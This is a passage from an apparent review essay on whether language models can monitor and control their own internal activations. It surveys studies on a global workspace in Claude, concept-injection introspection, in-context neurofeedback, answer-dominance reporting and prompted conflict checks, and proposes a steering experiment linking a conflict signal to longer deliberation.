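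This looks like the difference between processing that runs without working memory and processing that needs it. Gurnee and colleagues also report that when they suppress the workspace, Claude can still write fluently and understand its input but has trouble with more complex reasoning. That could be half of a double dissociation, unless fluent writing survives only because it is easier. The other half would be an intervention that disrupts the automatic processing and spares the reasoning, which may be impossible to find because a model can't reason about input it doesn't understand.

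The parallel with the brain is incomplete. In global workspace theory, specialised processes compete to enter the workspace, which sends information back to them through loops. A forward pass runs in only one direction, a difference that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that their report was still changing in the weeks before its release, partly in response to questions from two neuroscientists.

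### Reporting an injected thought

A model that can read its own activations should be able to report on them. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by injecting concepts into a model's activations and asking what it detected. He found that models could describe some of the injected concepts, and that a model told to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence could shift its activations towards that word.

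Gurnee and colleagues adapted the injection experiment to the workspace. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to name any thought it detected. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the activations on the question, Claude reported lightning. It named the injected concept in most trials, and the concept did not appear in the rest of the reply.

However, naming a thought is easier than noticing one. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", although they had injected nothing. "Elephant" was already prominent in the workspace while the model read the question, so the answer did reflect the model's activations. But a monitor would also have to detect whether there was anything unusual to report.

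### Learning from a score

*Neurofeedback* tests reading and control together. In human experiments, participants watch a signal computed from their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

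They used sentences that describe moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they projected the model's activations onto a chosen direction and turned the result into a label, 0 or 1. The model then read up to 256 sentences with their labels, without an explanation of what the labels meant, and did one of three tasks:

- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a new sentence whose activations match a given label.
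- **Implicit control:** shift the activations towards a given label while processing a sentence chosen by the researchers.

The models could do all three to some extent. They did best on the direction a probe had learned for telling moral from immoral sentences, and they did better on directions along which the activations vary more. Shifting the activations was much harder when the researchers chose the sentence. Even in the reporting task, the models fell well short of what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve, so Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their own processing.

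However, a model could succeed at reporting without monitoring itself. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping neighbours and those labelled 0 are about cheating them, anyone who reads the examples can label the next sentence. They can also write a new sentence that would be labelled 1. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

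### Keeping the text the same

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, argue that a proper test requires *privileged access*, meaning that the model can get the information from its internal states but an outsider who reads only its input and output cannot. Their example is an earlier finding about *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model that had seemed able to report its own temperature generally reported a high one after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. A different model could guess the temperature just as well from the text.

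Aoki and colleagues say the implicit control task has a similar weakness. A model asked to imitate label 1 may be planning to write a kind sentence when the researchers impose a different sentence, and its activations could reflect that plan.

In their own experiment, the researchers had the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave it a score after each. They told it to maximise the score but did not explain how they calculated it. For a neutral sentence, the score might come from a probe for positive sentiment. In one condition, more positive activations earned a higher score, and in another, more negative ones did. Since the text was always the same, a model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions between the two conditions.

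Instead, the sentiment scores of all four models rose in both conditions, and also when the feedback was random, so repetition alone seems to change the activations. Aoki and colleagues compared the conditions in 120 tests across models, layers and three topics (sentiment, morality and truth). Half the tests used the activations and half used the model's stated judgement of the sentence. The difference was significant and in the right direction in 45 tests, including 19 of the 30 for Qwen3-8B but only 6 of the 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. All the differences were small, at less than half a standard deviation for the activations.

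Even some of these differences may not reflect control. Once the activations lean towards positive sentiment, the model gets high scores in the condition that rewards positivity and low scores in the other. A conversation full of high scores might make the activations more positive because it reads like praise. This would fit the results, since 24 of the 45 significant ones were for sentiment.

### Who writes the sentence

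A model might raise its own score in three ways. It might learn from the scores which sentences do well, which requires no access to its activations. It might use information about its activations to choose a sentence. Or it might change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by having one model write the sentences and computing the score from another model's activations.

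They tested all 25 pairings of five models, including each model with itself. They used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Their analysis assumes that when a writer W works on a different model S, the change in the score is roughly

effect of W on S = average + skill of W + susceptibility of S

Suppose that writers move subjects' scores by 5 points on average, that W moves them by 6 points more than the average writer, and that S's score moves by 3 points more than the average subject's. W should then move S's score by 14 points. When a model writes for itself, the same formula predicts how far its score should move if it doesn't draw on its own activations. A larger shift would be a sign of privileged access.

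Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But they moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. Two other writers didn't move any model's scores, not even Gemma's or Qwen's. If Gemma and Qwen had succeeded only by changing how they processed the sentences, their scores should have moved regardless of which writer produced the sentences. At least part of their success must therefore have come from learning which sentences scored well.

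Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and told ten models either to raise or to lower the score. Seven showed no control. The other three showed a small gap between the two instructions. Gemma-4-31B's gap was 0.4 points, Qwen3.6-27B's was 1.1 and Qwen3.5-27B's was 1.8, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points. The score shown to the model was calculated in the same way under both instructions, so praise for positivity is a less likely explanation. The effect seems to be real, but it is tiny, and its source is unknown. Telling the two Qwen models how the score was calculated did not increase the gap.

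Models control their activations better when the instruction names the concept than in neurofeedback, where they have to work out what to represent from a number. Baldelli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kowalski and others in which almost every model could make a named concept more detectable in its activations while copying a sentence.

A model that fails at neurofeedback may still have a monitor for conflict. A person who reconsiders a doubtful answer is responding to a signal they already have, and doesn't need to change an arbitrary pattern of brain activity on request. Likewise, a model could have learned in training to respond to conflict and still be unable to control a direction in its activations that a researcher picked at random.

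### Reporting which answer is stronger

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) came closer to the kind of signal that dual process theory requires. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers, for example by claiming that the capital of France is New York and then asking for the capital. The models reasoned in text before they answered.

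To measure how strongly the activations represented each answer, the researchers copied a hidden state into a separate run of the model, where it replaced the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, the hidden state counted as representing Paris. The *dominance* of an answer is the share of the sampled layers and positions that represent it, and the difference

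D = dominance of the correct answer − dominance of the suggested answer

shows which of the two is stronger. On factual questions without a misleading claim, the median D in Gemma was 0.45. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an unreliable source such as Reddit, and to −0.40 when it cited an encyclopedia.

This is a graded measure of competition between two answers. On De Neys's account, deliberation should begin when the two answers are about equally strong, so reasoning should be longest when D is near zero. Researchers could check this without intervention by comparing D early in a response with the length of the rest. They would have to measure D before the model had written either answer, because otherwise the activations may just reflect the text already written.

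Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did intervene on the answers' strength, by adding a hidden state that represented the answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the model's preference towards that answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A shift counted even if it was too small to change the final answer. The intervention shows that these representations affect what the model decides, but not that a conflict between them makes it think for longer.

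They also tested whether the models could report how dominant one answer was. A model read 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 for low, middle or high dominance, without being told what the labels meant, and then labelled new questions. On the factual questions, Gemma was 42 to 48 percent accurate and Llama 46 to 54 percent, compared with 33 percent for chance. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Gemma did somewhat worse and Llama was barely above chance.

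The models could make such guesses from the text alone, because a question that cites an encyclopedia for a false claim tends to have a dominant false answer. The researchers therefore injected a hidden state representing the false answer and left the text unchanged. On factual questions, Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" 47 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the injection. In Llama, the injection also had a clear effect on factual questions but none on the pronoun task.

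So the reports depend on something in the activations besides the visible text. This is the best evidence that a model can read a signal related to conflict, but there is a simpler explanation. Injecting a state for "New York" may have much the same effect as writing "New York" in the prompt. If so, a model that had learned to give a high label to questions that suggest a false answer would change its label without monitoring anything.

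A stricter test would have the model label how close the two answers are in strength. The researchers could gradually strengthen the weaker answer until it matched the stronger one and then far exceeded it. If the model monitors conflict, the closeness it reports should peak when the answers are equally strong. If it only responds to the presence of "New York", the reported closeness should keep rising.

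### Prompts that order a check

Other researchers use the prompt to add a monitoring step. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on reasoning problems whose conclusions agreed or disagreed with common knowledge. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, the models were 72 percent accurate when logic and common knowledge agreed and 58 percent accurate when they conflicted. A method called *Flag & Reason* first asks the model whether a statement such as the conclusion is believable, then asks it separately to solve the problem. This reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points.

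The method is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether models monitor themselves. The prompt requires a check on every problem, so the model never has to detect which problems need one.

The results suggest that the check doesn't work by starting more deliberation. After flagging, the models' reasoning depended less on steps that express uncertainty or retrieve facts, and more on planning and calculation. Joishy and colleagues think that flagging separates what the model knows from what the problem assumes, so the conflict interferes less. The benefit disappeared when a single prompt asked the model to flag the conflict and solve the problem, which suggests that recognising a conflict isn't enough to improve the reasoning.

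The reported gap in accuracy comes from problems with valid arguments, so a prompt could narrow it either by improving reasoning or by making models more willing to accept any conclusion. Testing models on invalid arguments with believable conclusions would distinguish the two, because a model that merely accepted more conclusions would do worse on them.

### Changing the signal and measuring the reasoning

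None of these experiments changes a conflict signal and measures whether the model then deliberates more. Some work described earlier comes close. Lin and colleagues slowed a model down when its layers disagreed, but a program outside the model made that decision. Backtracking vectors produce backtracking directly, and Hu's study of conflict adaptation measured errors rather than the length of reasoning. To test for a monitor, researchers would have to change only the conflict signal and let the model respond.

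Researchers would first need to separate the conflict signal from its consequences. If a model writes longer answers on conflict items, its activations at the end of the question may already contain a plan for a long answer. Subtracting the activations on no-conflict twins would leave this plan in the resulting vector, and adding the vector would lengthen the reasoning even in a model that had no monitor. A better comparison is with hard items that have no lure but lead to equally long answers, because the plan would be present in both sets and would mostly cancel out.

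The researchers would apply the resulting vector only to the tokens of the question, before the model starts to write. They would lower the signal on the bat-and-ball problem to its level on the twin, and raise it on the twin to its level on the original. In both cases, they would use a lens to check that "10 cents" and "5 cents" remained as strong as before, because lowering the signal might also remove the lure and leave the model with nothing to deliberate about.

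Suppose a model normally writes 400 tokens on conflict items and gives the lure 10 percent of the time. On the twins, it writes 150 tokens and gets 2 percent wrong. If the signal triggers deliberation, lowering it on conflict items might cut the reasoning to 200 tokens and raise lure answers to 40 percent. Raising it on the twins might lengthen the reasoning to 300 tokens, but the model should still conclude that the ball costs 10 cents. Random vectors of the same magnitude should not produce either change.

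Like the steering vectors discussed earlier, the vector might change only the length of the reasoning, or make the model abandon correct answers on the twins. Neither result would be evidence of a monitor. If nothing changed, the model would not be using the signal, even if a probe could detect it accurately.

A positive result would link self-monitoring to the decision to deliberate, but a single process could produce it. The single network that Leibo and colleagues describe could pass this test just by having learned to think longer when two answers compete.
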